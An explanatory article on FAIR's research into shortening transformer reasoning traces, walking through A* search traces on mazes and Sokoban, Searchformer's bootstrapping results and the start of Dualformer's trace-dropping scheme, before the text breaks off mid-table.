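# FAIR's work on compressing reasoning traces: Searchformer, Dualformer and Token Assorted

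## What is a reasoning trace, and why did researchers at FAIR want shorter ones?

A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that an AI model writes between a question and its answer. Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. A model can reply "11:05" at once, or it can first write a trace: 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and another 25 minutes makes 11:05. A trace often makes answers to hard questions more accurate, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive.

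Between February 2024 and February 2025, an overlapping group of researchers at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, released three papers on making traces shorter. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks to write out every step of a search through a maze or a puzzle, then trained one of them further on the shortest of its own successful searches to produce Searchformer. Later that year, *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) randomly deleted parts of the written-out searches during training, so that a single model could answer with or without a trace. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) worked mostly on reasoning in ordinary language and replaced the first part of each trace with a few learned codes.

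### Tokens, and what each one costs

All the models in these papers are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes in and produces tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a chatbot, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The maze experiments use a tiny artificial vocabulary in which a token is a keyword such as "wall" or "plan", a coordinate, or a cost.

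The maze models have two parts. An encoder turns the prompt (the description of the task) into a list of vectors, and a decoder builds the response one token at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the response, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. It stops when it draws the token that marks the end. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same model can give different responses to the same prompt.

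Training uses pairs of prompts and correct responses. For every position in the response, the model sees the prompt and the correct tokens so far, and training pushes up the probability that it gives to the correct next token. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the response, the quantity to minimise for one example is

loss = −1/(m−1) × [log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)]

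Lehnert and colleagues divide by m−1 to give short responses more weight. Without this division, an example of 3,000 tokens would count for about a hundred times as much as an example of 30. The formula treats the trace and the answer alike, so a model trained on responses that contain traces learns to write traces of the same kind. All three methods make use of this by changing the traces in the training data, and they leave next-token training as it is.

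Researchers call a trace written in ordinary language a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term for language models in 2022, when they put worked examples into prompts and got worked answers back. Other researchers then trained models directly on step-by-step solutions. Researchers usually explain why writing out steps helps by pointing out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that writes steps before answering can use each step as input for the next, which in effect makes the network deeper.

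But the extra computation takes time. The decoder runs once for each token, in sequence, so a trace of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs before the answer begins. Each token has to take account of all the tokens before it, so a sequence of n tokens needs a table of n × n entries (the attention map), and doubling the length makes the table four times as large. Longer traces also slow down training. In the Dualformer paper, Su and colleagues report that training on mazes of 30 × 30 cells took 36 hours on eight GPUs with complete traces and 30 hours with partly deleted ones.

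Su, Zhu and colleagues write that much of the text in a chain of thought in ordinary language serves to make it coherent and contributes little to the reasoning. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell which words in a given chain of thought mattered to the reasoning. Mazes are easier to study because an algorithm supplies the trace and every token in it has an exact meaning.

### A* on a maze of nine cells

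The algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), a textbook method for finding a lowest-cost path. For each position n that it reaches, A* records c(n), the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. It then always continues from the position with the lowest sum c(n) + h(n). If the estimate is never higher than the true remaining cost, A* returns a lowest-cost path.

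In a maze, each move adds 1 to the length of the route. The estimate is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal. It ignores walls, which can only make the route longer, so it is never too high.

A* keeps a frontier of positions that it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed set of positions that it has expanded, meaning it has looked at all their neighbours. The trace is a log of changes to these sets. A create clause records that a position has joined the frontier, and a close clause records that A* has taken a position off the frontier and expanded it. Every clause has five tokens: the word "create" or "close", the two coordinates, c(n) and h(n). The cost tokens carry a letter c to distinguish them from coordinates.

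Lehnert and colleagues illustrate the notation with a 3 × 3 maze whose start is (0, 2) and whose goal is (1, 0). Here is the whole trace, clause by clause.

| Clause | What happens in the search |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start joins the frontier. The goal is one column and two rows away, so the estimate is 3. |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | The start is the only candidate, and A* expands it. |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | The start has one open neighbour. Its other neighbour, (1, 2), is a wall. |
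| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Again there is only one candidate. |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Two new cells come into reach. This is one of them. |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | This is the other, with the same cost and the same estimate. |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | The two cells tie, and A* happens to take (0, 0). |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal joins the frontier, three moves from the start. |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | A* takes the goal off the frontier, and the search is over. |

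That makes five create clauses and four close clauses, 45 tokens in all. When A* expands (0, 0), it does not log (0, 1) again because it already has a cheaper route to that cell. To get the plan, the algorithm follows its route back from the goal to the start, cell by cell. Written from start to goal, the plan is "plan 0 2", "plan 0 1", "plan 0 0" and "plan 1 0", another 12 tokens.

A path through (1, 1) would also have reached the goal in three moves, so this maze has two shortest plans, and only the tie-breaking rule decides which one A* returns. Lehnert and colleagues made one set of training data with a fixed rule and another in which A* broke ties at random. Random tie-breaking can produce several correct traces of different lengths for the same maze, and a model trained on such data learns to vary its searches too.

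The trace could also be considerably shorter than these 45 tokens. Each close clause repeats four tokens that a create clause has already given. Anyone with the coordinates and the goal can work out the estimates. Cell (1, 1) contributes nothing to the plan, although that could not be known in advance. In a large maze, most of the trace may consist of such cells. For this maze, a solution-only model, which writes only the plan, needs 12 tokens, while a search-augmented model, which writes the full trace and then the plan, needs 57.

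On realistic tasks the gap is much wider. Traces made the responses in the Searchformer experiments 10 to 100 times as long. Su and colleagues found that models trained on complete traces produced traces averaging 1,538 tokens on 30 × 30 mazes and 3,600 on the puzzle game Sokoban. For comparison, Lehnert and colleagues cite an average of about 600 tokens for the sequences Meta used to fine-tune its language model Llama 2 to human preferences. Some of the Sokoban sequences from Lehnert's team ran to almost 100,000 tokens, too long to fit in GPU memory. The team therefore kept only sequences of up to 10,000 tokens, which excluded the puzzles that required the longest A* searches.

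The length of a trace can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest plan, so buying more hardware only helps for a while. Lehnert and colleagues call this growth the main limitation of their method.

### Mazes, Sokoban and the best of 64 answers

The first two papers use the same two domains and the same data. To make a maze, a program turns between 30% and 50% of the cells of a square grid into walls, picks a start and a goal at random, and runs A*. It keeps the maze only if the shortest plan has at least as many steps as the grid has rows, which removes trivial mazes. The prompt lists the start, the goal and every wall.

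Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked cells called docks. The worker cannot pull boxes, so one careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The puzzles in these papers have a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall cells. They are harder for A* than mazes because each position in the search combines the locations of the worker and both boxes, and there are far more combinations than cells. A* computes its estimate by adding up the Manhattan distances from each box to its nearest dock.

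A few lines of ordinary code can solve these tasks without a neural network, as Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge. The tasks are useful for experiments because researchers can generate an endless supply of new examples, each with a known shortest plan and a trace that is correct by construction. The drawback is that the test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks. The researchers removed duplicates, so the test tasks are new to the model, but they are the same kind of task it was trained on.

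To score a model, the researchers sample 64 responses to each test task. A program extracts the plan from each response, regardless of the trace, and checks whether the plan is valid and as short as possible. A task counts as solved if at least one of the 64 plans passes. The share of tasks solved is the optimal rate (best of 64), which Lehnert and colleagues call "any-optimal-64" and Su and colleagues call "1-Optimal-64".

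This score is lenient. If a model has a probability p of writing a shortest plan in any one response, the probability of at least one success in 64 is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. That is 47% when p is 1%, and 96% when p is 5%. A model could therefore have an optimal rate above 90% while failing to find a shortest plan in most of its responses to most tasks. It may do better than that, and the Dualformer paper adds stricter measures, such as the share of tasks with at least three optimal plans among the 64. Sample size also matters. Lehnert and colleagues tested on 200 Sokoban puzzles, so each puzzle changes the score by half a percentage point, while Su and colleagues used 1,000 tasks in each domain.

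The lenient score still has some use, because someone using such a model could check all 64 plans against the walls and keep the shortest valid one, which would be optimal if any of the 64 were. But this would take a lot of computation. At 1,538 tokens a trace, 64 responses to one 30 × 30 maze come to about 98,000 tokens, before counting the plans. Shortening the average trace by one token would therefore save 64 tokens per maze.

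### The authors, and Meta's job cuts of October 2025

Seven FAIR researchers wrote the Searchformer paper: Lucas Lehnert, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, DiJia Su, Qinqing Zheng, Paul McVay, Michael Rabbat and Yuandong Tian. It appeared at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), according to the Dualformer paper's reference list. Five of the seven (Su, Sukhbaatar, Rabbat, Tian and Zheng) went on to write Dualformer. Su, Zheng and Tian wrote Token Assorted, released as a preprint, with Hanlin Zhu and Jiantao Jiao of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yingchen Xu of Meta and University College London.

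Dualformer was motivated by two criticisms of Searchformer: Searchformer always writes a long trace, even when a short one would do, and the extra training that shortens its traces takes a lot of computation. Token Assorted keeps the idea of randomly varying traces during training but applies it to a different kind of replacement.

On 22 October 2025 Meta told staff that it was cutting roughly 600 jobs in its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Fortune (2025) listed FAIR among the teams affected, along with product and infrastructure teams. Meta cut no jobs at the newer TBD Lab, where many of its highly paid recent hires worked.

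At least two of the authors now work elsewhere. Tian, a former director at FAIR, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI systems that improve themselves and had raised $650 million by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). The investor GV also names him as a co-founder in *Recursive Superintelligence*. Rabbat is vice-president for world models at AMI, the start-up of Meta's former AI chief Yann LeCun, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. It is unclear from these reports whether either man lost his job in the cuts or chose to leave.

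### Accuracy and legibility

A shorter trace saves time and computation, but it may make the model less accurate. If a model does part of its work by writing, removing some of the writing may remove some of the work. Su, Zhu and colleagues report that earlier methods that removed the steps from a chain of thought, or moved them into the network's internal vectors, produced models that were less accurate than those with complete traces. But the 3 × 3 maze shows how much of a trace can be repetition, which a model may well not need. Experiments are needed to find out how much can be removed, and which parts.

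Shortening a trace may also make it less legible, meaning harder for a person or a simple program to read and check. The full trace of the 3 × 3 maze is easy to check. A short program could confirm that every new cell borders on an expanded one, that its cost is one higher, that its estimate is the Manhattan distance, and that A* always expanded a cell with the lowest sum on the frontier. The program could not make the last of these checks if the close clauses were removed, and it would have no arithmetic to verify if the cost tokens were removed. If a learned code replaced the first few clauses, a reader would need the network that translates codes back into text to tell which cells the search had visited. The optimal rate would not reflect any of these losses, because the scoring program checks only the plan.

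## What does a model gain from writing out an A* search before it answers?

Lehnert and colleagues compared search-augmented models, which write the A* trace before the plan, with solution-only models, which write only the plan. They trained both kinds from random weights on the same tasks and nothing else, so neither had learned anything from ordinary text.

The maze models came in three sizes, with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All of them trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 16 examples, or 6.4 million examples in total, whatever the size of the training set. A model with 100,000 training mazes was therefore trained on each one 64 times.

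### Fixed and random tie-breaking

A* does not specify the order in which it looks at a cell's neighbours, or which cell it takes when several share the lowest sum. In the deterministic data, fixed rules settle both, so each maze has exactly one correct response. The model must learn these rules from the examples, and its response counts as correct only if it matches the output of A* token for token.

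In the randomized data, A* makes both choices at random. In the 3 × 3 maze, cells (0, 0) and (1, 1) tie with a sum of 3, so A* may log them in either order and may expand either one first. If it expands (0, 0), the goal joins the frontier, also with a sum of 3. A* can then expand (1, 1) before it takes the goal, which makes the trace at least one clause longer without changing the plan. All of these are correct A* searches, because chance only decides between cells with equal sums.

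When a two-way tie is broken at random, a model can't predict the outcome, so it minimizes training loss by giving each continuation a probability of about one half. A model trained on such data therefore varies its searches. This makes exact matching useless as a score, so the researchers use the optimal rate (best of 64) instead. Scores from the two kinds of data are not comparable, because exact matching allows one attempt and requires the trace to match exactly, while the optimal rate allows 64 attempts and ignores the trace.

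### Mazes

On the deterministic data, Lehnert and colleagues report that search-augmented models wrote responses thousands of tokens long without an error for more than 90% of the test mazes. For a response of 2,000 tokens, that requires an error rate of about one token in 19,000. They call this surprising, since small errors usually accumulate when a network predicts a long series of steps, and they explain it by the decoder's access to every earlier token. Each entry in the trace is also a small problem, such as finding the frontier cell with the lowest sum, which probably helps. A solution-only model has to get the first move of a 30-step path right without writing out any of these intermediate steps.

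The 90% figure does not hold for every maze size. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from FAIR, lists exact-match scores from the Searchformer experiments for models trained on 100,000 mazes.

| Model | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only, 15M parameters | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Solution-only, 175M parameters | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
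| Search-augmented, 175M parameters | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |

The trace adds very little on small mazes. On 30 × 30 mazes, the search-augmented model scores 70%, which is lower than on smaller mazes but far ahead of the solution-only model. Making the solution-only model almost twelve times as large raised its score on the 30 × 30 mazes by only six points.

The randomized data show the same pattern. Su and colleagues trained 15-million-parameter models of both kinds on 100,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 new mazes of each size.

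| Maze | Solution-only, optimal rate | Search-augmented, optimal rate | Average trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 tokens |
| 20 × 20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 tokens |
| 25 × 25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 tokens |
| 30 × 30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |

As the mazes grow, the search-augmented model writes about three times as much and its score hardly changes, while the solution-only model's score falls by more than half. Lehnert and colleagues attribute this to computation on demand, since a longer search gives the model more steps to compute with. A solution-only model has to learn direct correlations between a maze's layout and its shortest path, and many of those correlations may be accidents of the training set. The results fit this explanation, but they don't distinguish the benefit of more computation from the benefit of correct steps. Later experiments with corrupted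 traces try to separate the two.

The researchers also varied the size of the training set. For search-augmented models on the randomized data, they found that the number of parameters made a significant difference only with the smallest set, 50,000 mazes. Solution-only models improved mainly with more examples. On the deterministic data, those trained on the largest sets matched the worst of the search-augmented models.

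### Sokoban

The gap is much smaller in Sokoban. Lehnert and colleagues trained on randomized A* data and tested on 200 new puzzles. They counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of 64 plans worked, even if it was longer than necessary.

| Parameters | Model | Solved | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45M | Solution-only | 90.3 ± 1.0% | 86.8 ± 0.3% |
| 45M | Search-augmented | 92.5 ± 1.0% | 90.8 ± 1.6% |
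| 175M | Solution-only | 95.7 ± 0.2% | 90.0 ± 0.8% |
| 175M | Search-augmented | 95.2 ± 0.9% | 93.2 ± 1.0% |
| about 750M | Solution-only | 96.5 ± 0.1% | 92.2 ± 1.2% |

At 45 million parameters, the search-augmented model finds the shortest solution to eight more of the 200 puzzles than the solution-only model does, and at 175 million, to about six more. At the larger size, both models solve the same number of puzzles, so the trace only helps the model find the shortest solution more often. Lehnert and colleagues also point out that the 175-million-parameter search-augmented model slightly outperforms a solution-only model four times its size, but that lead is one percentage point, or two puzzles, which is within the margin of error.

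The advantage at the smallest size seems real. When Su and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 puzzles with models of 46 million parameters, the search-augmented model reached 92.9% and the solution-only model 86.8%.

Search helps less in the harder domain, possibly because of how the puzzles were selected. The team's limit of 10,000 tokens per sequence removed the puzzles on which A* had to search longest, and a model that cannot search would presumably have done worst on those.

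### Ten times fewer examples

In their abstract, Lehnert and colleagues claim that their models outperform solution-only models while being 5 to 10 times smaller and using a training set one tenth the size. The training-set comparison is fair as a count of examples, but a trace makes a response 10 to 100 times as long. 100,000 search-augmented responses therefore contain at least as many tokens as a million solution-only responses, and up to ten times as many.

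The search-augmented models also used more computation. Both kinds of model trained for the same number of steps with the same number of examples per step, so the search-augmented models processed at least ten times as many response tokens in training. At test time both kinds got 64 attempts, but the search-augmented models' attempts were far longer.

How much this matters depends on what is scarce. Maze examples are easy to generate, and recording their traces takes no extra search, because A* has to run anyway to find the shortest plan. In a field where solved problems are scarce, written-out searches for those problems would probably be even scarcer. The result shows that a model trained on traces needs fewer different mazes before it can handle new ones, but it gives no reason to think that training such a model takes less compute.

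Using the same computation to train the solution-only models for longer would probably not have let them catch up. Nolte and colleagues trained solution-only models for up to 3,000 passes through 100,000 mazes of another type. On 10 × 10 grids, the models kept improving on the training mazes but stalled at around 50% on new ones.

More attempts at test time would probably not have helped the solution-only model either. In Su and colleagues' experiments, it found a shortest plan at least once for 30.0% of the 30 × 30 mazes, and at least three times for 26.0%. If it succeeded only by rare luck, it would have found three for far fewer mazes than it found one. The model seems to find a shortest plan either repeatedly or never, in which case a few hundred more samples would add little. So on large mazes, with 100,000 training examples, the trace seems to give the model something it would not gain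 from spending the same computation on plans alone.

Nolte and colleagues got much of that gain without traces by changing the training task. Their method hides a random share of the path, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to fill in the hidden tokens from the rest. Ordinary next-token training always supplies the correct path so far, so a model can learn to continue a path without planning one. With hidden tokens, it has to predict steps far ahead. A model with 8 million parameters trained this way reached 85.5% on the deterministic 30 × 30 mazes, against 70.2% for the search-augmented model with 175 million.

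This comparison isn't matched, because the smaller model trained for up to 3,000 passes and has 20 decoder layers, while the larger one trained for 64 passes and has nine. But Nolte and colleagues also compared the two training tasks on their own type of maze, using models of equal size. On 30 × 30 grids, the model trained to predict hidden tokens scored 93.8%, and the one trained to predict the next token scored 18.8%. A good part of the weakness of solution-only models therefore seems to come from how they learn, and a trace is one remedy for it.

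### Written searches in a number game

Two months after the Searchformer paper, a group mostly at Stanford reported a similar gain from much messier searches. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by computing (74 + 24) − (36 + 44).

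One of their models trained on correct solutions like this one, and the other trained on complete searches, including dead ends, from twelve simple search programs. Both had 250 million parameters, started from scratch, and trained for the same number of steps on the same 500,000 problems. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, so the search model had 285,000 correct solutions in its training data, while the other model had 500,000. On new sets of numbers, the search model still solved 51.27% of the problems, compared with 25.73% for the other model.

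Unlike A* traces, the written searches leave out the estimates that guide the search, and they mix several strategies, so the model has no single algorithm to copy. When Gandhi and colleagues compared the positions their model visited with those each program visited, the closest match scored only 0.57 out of 1. They describe the Searchformer work as aiming to imitate A* closely and then improve efficiency, and their own work as aiming to discover new strategies. There is modest evidence of such discovery, since after further training on its own attempts, the model solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs had solved.

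Length also limited Gandhi and colleagues to four starting numbers, because a search with five can take 60,000 tokens and their model could handle only 4,096 at a time. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), they also used rules of thumb to keep the searches short, which made the searches less successful.

A Harvard group later studied the same game and did equalize computation at test time. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained on depth-first searches, which follow one path to its end before backing up, with ones trained only on correct solutions. The search model wrote one response of up to 4,096 tokens. The solution model used the same amount of computation on many separate attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The solution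 model solved more Countdown problems at every budget, but the search model solved more hard Sudoku puzzles, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

Much of the doubling that Gandhi and colleagues found may come from the extra computation that a long search uses, although the Harvard models were much smaller and learned from one type of search. Qin and colleagues found that their search model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the depth-first program it learned from, while the solution model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the problems it solved. Mazes may suit search training better than Countdown does, because they have a good shortest-path algorithm for a model to copy and Countdown has no comparable one.

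The other handicap Qin and colleagues identified was wordiness, because a model that has to write down every step gets no practice at doing steps internally. They therefore trained another Countdown model on searches with one intermediate step left out, and it performed about as well as the solution model.

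## How did Searchformer come to search in fewer steps than A*?

A search-augmented model imitates A*, so its traces are about as long as the ones it learned from. To shorten them, Lehnert and colleagues had such a model write many searches for each training puzzle, then trained it further on the shortest ones that worked. They call the method search dynamics bootstrapping and the resulting model Searchformer. They tried it on Sokoban with their 45-million-parameter model. One round works like this:

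1. For each of the 100,000 training puzzles, sample 32 responses from the model, each with a trace and a plan.
2. Throw away every response that does not end in an optimal plan.
3. Take the shortest response that is left. If it is shorter than the stored one for that puzzle, put it in the new training set. Otherwise reuse the stored one.
4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the new set.

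The next round samples from the improved model. The researchers ran three rounds and kept the test puzzles out of all of them.

The third step keeps every puzzle in the training set, including those the model failed 32 times. If the set contained only the model's successes, it would drift towards easy puzzles.

A* supplies the original traces and the length of each shortest plan, and is not used in training after that. Lehnert and colleagues contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, in which a hand-written tree search keeps producing better moves for the network to learn from. In bootstrapping, the improvement comes from selecting among the model's own outputs.

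### Where the variation comes from

A model trained on deterministic A* data would generate 32 nearly identical searches, leaving little to select from, so bootstrapping has to start from a model trained on the randomized data.

The two ties in the 3 × 3 maze show how much chance alone can do, since they leave four possible searches.

| Cells expanded after (0, 1) | Length of the trace |
|---|---|
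| (0, 0), goal | 45 tokens |
| (1, 1), goal | 50 tokens |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), goal | 55 tokens |
| (1, 1), (0, 0), goal | 55 tokens |

Expanding (1, 1) adds extra tokens to the trace because it adds another cell, (2, 1), to the frontier. If A* breaks each tie with a fair coin, the four searches are equally likely and the average trace has 51.25 tokens. A model that imitated this perfectly would almost certainly produce the 45-token trace at least once in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on that trace would make its searches of this maze 12% shorter than the A* average, even though each would still be a correct A* search.

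A programmer could get part of the same saving by changing A*'s tie-breaking rule to favour the cell with the lower estimate. This rules out both 55-token searches and lowers the average to 47.5 tokens.

The model gives some probability to every token, so when sampled it also sometimes expands a position out of order or leaves out a clause that an A* trace would include. A response with such deviations still goes into the training set if it is short and its plan is optimal.

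### Three rounds on Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues tested the model on the same 200 puzzles after each round. In the last column, a higher length ratio means that the model's traces are shorter relative to A*'s.

| Model | Solved | Optimal rate | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before bootstrapping | 92.5 ± 1.0% | 90.8 ± 1.6% | 0.919 |
| Round 1 | 95.5 ± 1.0% | 93.5 ± 1.0% | 1.062 |
| Round 2 | 96.0 ± 0.5% | 93.4 ± 0.6% | 1.181 |
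| Round 3 | 95.5 ± 0.8% | 93.7 ± 1.6% | 1.343 |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. The later rounds shortened the traces but did not change the optimal rate. The ratio rose in every round without levelling off, so a fourth round would probably have shortened the traces further.

The rise from 90.8% to 93.7% on 200 puzzles amounts to about six puzzles, which is not much given the margins of error. Su and colleagues later repeated the procedure and tested it on 1,000 puzzles. Their optimal rate rose from 92.9% to 94.5%, and the share of puzzles with at least three optimal plans among the 64 rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. So bootstrapping seems to make the model more reliable. It also makes the model's correct plans less varied, with the average number of different ones per puzzle falling from 2.91 to 2.48.

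It is less clear why accuracy improved, since the original training data already contained only optimal plans. Shorter traces may have helped by giving the model fewer chances to make a mistake. But the model also trained for 10,000 extra steps in each round, which might have improved accuracy even on the old data.

Lehnert and colleagues also report that the share of individual responses ending in an optimal plan rose from 56.3% before bootstrapping to 60.1% after three rounds. Another 4.4% of the final model's responses gave a plan that worked but was too long, twice the share before bootstrapping. The remaining 35.5% contained no working plan. A single attempt at a puzzle is therefore far less reliable than one might expect from an optimal rate of 93.7%.

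### Two measures of length

Searchformer's best-known result is that its traces are 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Lehnert and colleagues took the test puzzles for which the model found an optimal plan and averaged the length of its traces for each one. They ran the randomized A* the same number of times on each puzzle and compared the averages. The 26.8% is the average saving after the third round, although they write "up to 26.8%" in the abstract. The saving on a single puzzle can be larger or smaller.

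In an earlier abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Lehnert and colleagues reported that Searchformer solved 93.5% of puzzles and used up to 12.7% fewer steps than A*. The share of puzzles solved optimally after round 1 was also 93.5%, so the earlier version may have stopped after fewer rounds.

The length ratio of 1.343 is a separate measure from the 26.8% reduction in trace length. It compares A*'s trace with only the shortest trace that the model produced for each puzzle, and A*'s is on average 34.3% longer. Expressed the same way, the 26.8% reduction means that A*'s traces are 36.6% longer.

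These numbers are hard to reconcile. The shortest of many traces should show a bigger saving than the average trace, but here the saving is slightly smaller. The ratio of 0.919 before bootstrapping is odd for the same reason. The model's average trace was about as long as A*'s, so its shortest should have been shorter than A*'s, which would put the ratio above 1. The rise from 0.919 to 1.343 is therefore easier to interpret than either number alone, and it implies that the shortest traces became roughly a third shorter over the three rounds.

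### What "fewer steps than A*" means

Lehnert and colleagues measure search steps by the number of tokens in a trace. The two are closely related, but Sokoban clauses vary in length. Each clause lists the worker, the boxes and the two costs, and in the printed example it leaves out any box that is already on a dock. A clause therefore takes 12 tokens when both boxes are off the docks, nine when one is on a dock and six when both are. A search that gets a box onto a dock early uses fewer tokens for the same number of positions.

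Searchformer was compared with a version of A* whose estimate of the moves remaining ignores the walking the worker must do to get behind a box. In the printed example, the estimate at the start is 3, while the shortest plan takes 12 moves. With an estimate that low, A* explores many positions that lead nowhere, and its trace for this small puzzle is 2,583 tokens long. A better estimate would shorten A*'s traces without any neural network, and Lehnert and colleagues suggest adding one as future work.

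A* also does some of its work to guarantee that its plan is the shortest. Suppose the shortest plan has 12 moves and a position on the frontier has a sum of 10. A* cannot rule out a 10-move plan through that position without expanding it, so it has to do so before returning the 12-move plan, however it breaks ties. Searchformer doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, so it can skip a position that resembles the dead ends in its training data. Confirming that Searchformer's plan is the shortest still requires A* or a similar algorithm.

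The 26.8% saving also covers only puzzles that the model solved optimally. When its plan worked but was longer than necessary, its trace was on average longer than A*'s. Among the optimally solved puzzles, the saving does not seem to come only from the easy ones. Lehnert and colleagues plotted the model's traces against A*'s for each puzzle and found reductions on long searches too.

Searchformer takes fewer search steps than A*, but this doesn't make it faster. The model performs tens of millions of multiplications and additions to write one token, while an ordinary A* program handles a whole position with a few additions and look-ups. Searchformer's shorter searches save computation relative to a neural network that writes out the full A* search.

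### A saving of 27% or 9%

Su and colleagues measured trace length differently when they repeated the three rounds. They averaged over all 64 responses to each of their 1,000 test puzzles, whether or not the plans worked.

| Model | Average trace | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Before bootstrapping | 3,600 tokens | |
| Round 1 | 3,785 tokens | 5% longer |
| Round 2 | 3,507 tokens | 3% shorter |
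| Round 3 | 3,283 tokens | 9% shorter |

The baseline here is the model before bootstrapping, whereas Lehnert and colleagues used A* itself. The difference probably matters little, since the base model's successful traces were about as long as A*'s.

Including the failures matters more. As a rough check, suppose that successful and failed traces start out equally long, and that bootstrapping shortens the successful ones by 26.8% but leaves the failed ones unchanged. If 60.1% of responses succeed, as in the first experiment, the overall average falls by 16%, so including the failures could account for more than half of the gap between 27% and 9%. To account for all of it, the failed traces would have to become about 18% longer. That is possible, and it would explain why the average rose in round 1, but the published averages do not separate failures from successes.

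An average over token counts also gives the most weight to the puzzles with the longest traces, so it falls less if the savings on those are smaller. The two teams started from different models as well. Su and colleagues trained theirs for 800,000 steps, while Lehnert and colleagues list 80,000 for Sokoban. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, Su and colleagues' base model was trained for ten times as many steps, which may have left less for bootstrapping to improve.

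The 26.8% figure describes the model's successful searches, but the 9% is more useful to anyone paying for the computation, because failed responses cost as much per token as successful ones.

### The cost of three rounds

Each round samples 32 responses to each of 100,000 puzzles, which makes 3.2 million responses, or 9.6 million over three rounds. Fine-tuning is a small part of the computation, since it adds only 30,000 steps to the 800,000 that Su and colleagues used for their base model.

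If the training puzzles need traces about as long as those for the test puzzles, the three rounds of sampling generated about 35 billion tokens. The final model saves 317 tokens per response compared with the base model, so it would have to write about 110 million responses, enough for 1.7 million puzzles at 64 attempts each, to make up for the sampling. A heavily used model might reach that number, but a research model for 7 × 7 Sokoban never will. In these experiments, the better argument for bootstrapping is that it made the model more reliable.

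### What the selection does not check

A response gets into the new training set if it is short enough and its plan is optimal. The procedure doesn't test whether the trace is a valid search. In the 3 × 3 maze, a model could leave out the clause "create 1 1 c2 c1" and still give the right plan. The trace would shrink to 40 tokens, shorter than any correct A* search of that maze, and bootstrapping would select it over all of them. The test scores would not reveal the omission either, because they depend only on the plan.

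Searchformer's traces could therefore have become shorter in at least three ways. The model may have learned how to break ties, it may have learned to skip unpromising positions, or it may have stopped writing down some of the positions it considers. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model no longer imitates A* and has discovered a new way of solving the puzzles. The length of the traces cannot show whether they are right, because each of the three changes would shorten them.

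There is some evidence that Searchformer leaves out parts of the search. Su and colleagues noticed that it writes shorter traces that only sketch the search, although it learned from complete A* traces. This was one of the observations that led them to delete parts of the training traces on purpose.

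## How can dropping parts of a trace give one model a fast mode and a slow mode?

Su and colleagues chose which kinds of entry to drop from the A* traces, whereas bootstrapping leaves the choice of what disappears to chance and selection. During training, they randomly deleted these entries and occasionally deleted the whole trace, so that the same network also practised answering directly. The resulting model, Dualformer, can answer with a trace (slow mode) or without one (fast mode). The names come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The random deletion has a precedent in dropout, a standard training method that switches off random units of a network.

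### Four levels of dropping

A program can easily delete close clauses, cost tokens and create clauses from an A* trace. Su and colleagues combined these deletions into four levels, each removing more than the last. Here is what each level does to the trace of the 3 × 3 maze.

| Level | Deleted | Left in the trace | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | All nine clauses | 45 |
| Level 1 | All close clauses | create 0 2 c0 c3, create 0 1 c1 c2, create 0 0 c2 c1, create 1 1 c2 c1, create 1 0 c3 c0 | 25 |
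| Level 2 | All cost tokens as well | create 0 2, create 0 1, create 0 0, create 1 1, create 1 0 | 15 |
| Level 3 | A random 30% of the create clauses as well | For example: create 0 2, create 0 0, create 1 0 | about 10 |
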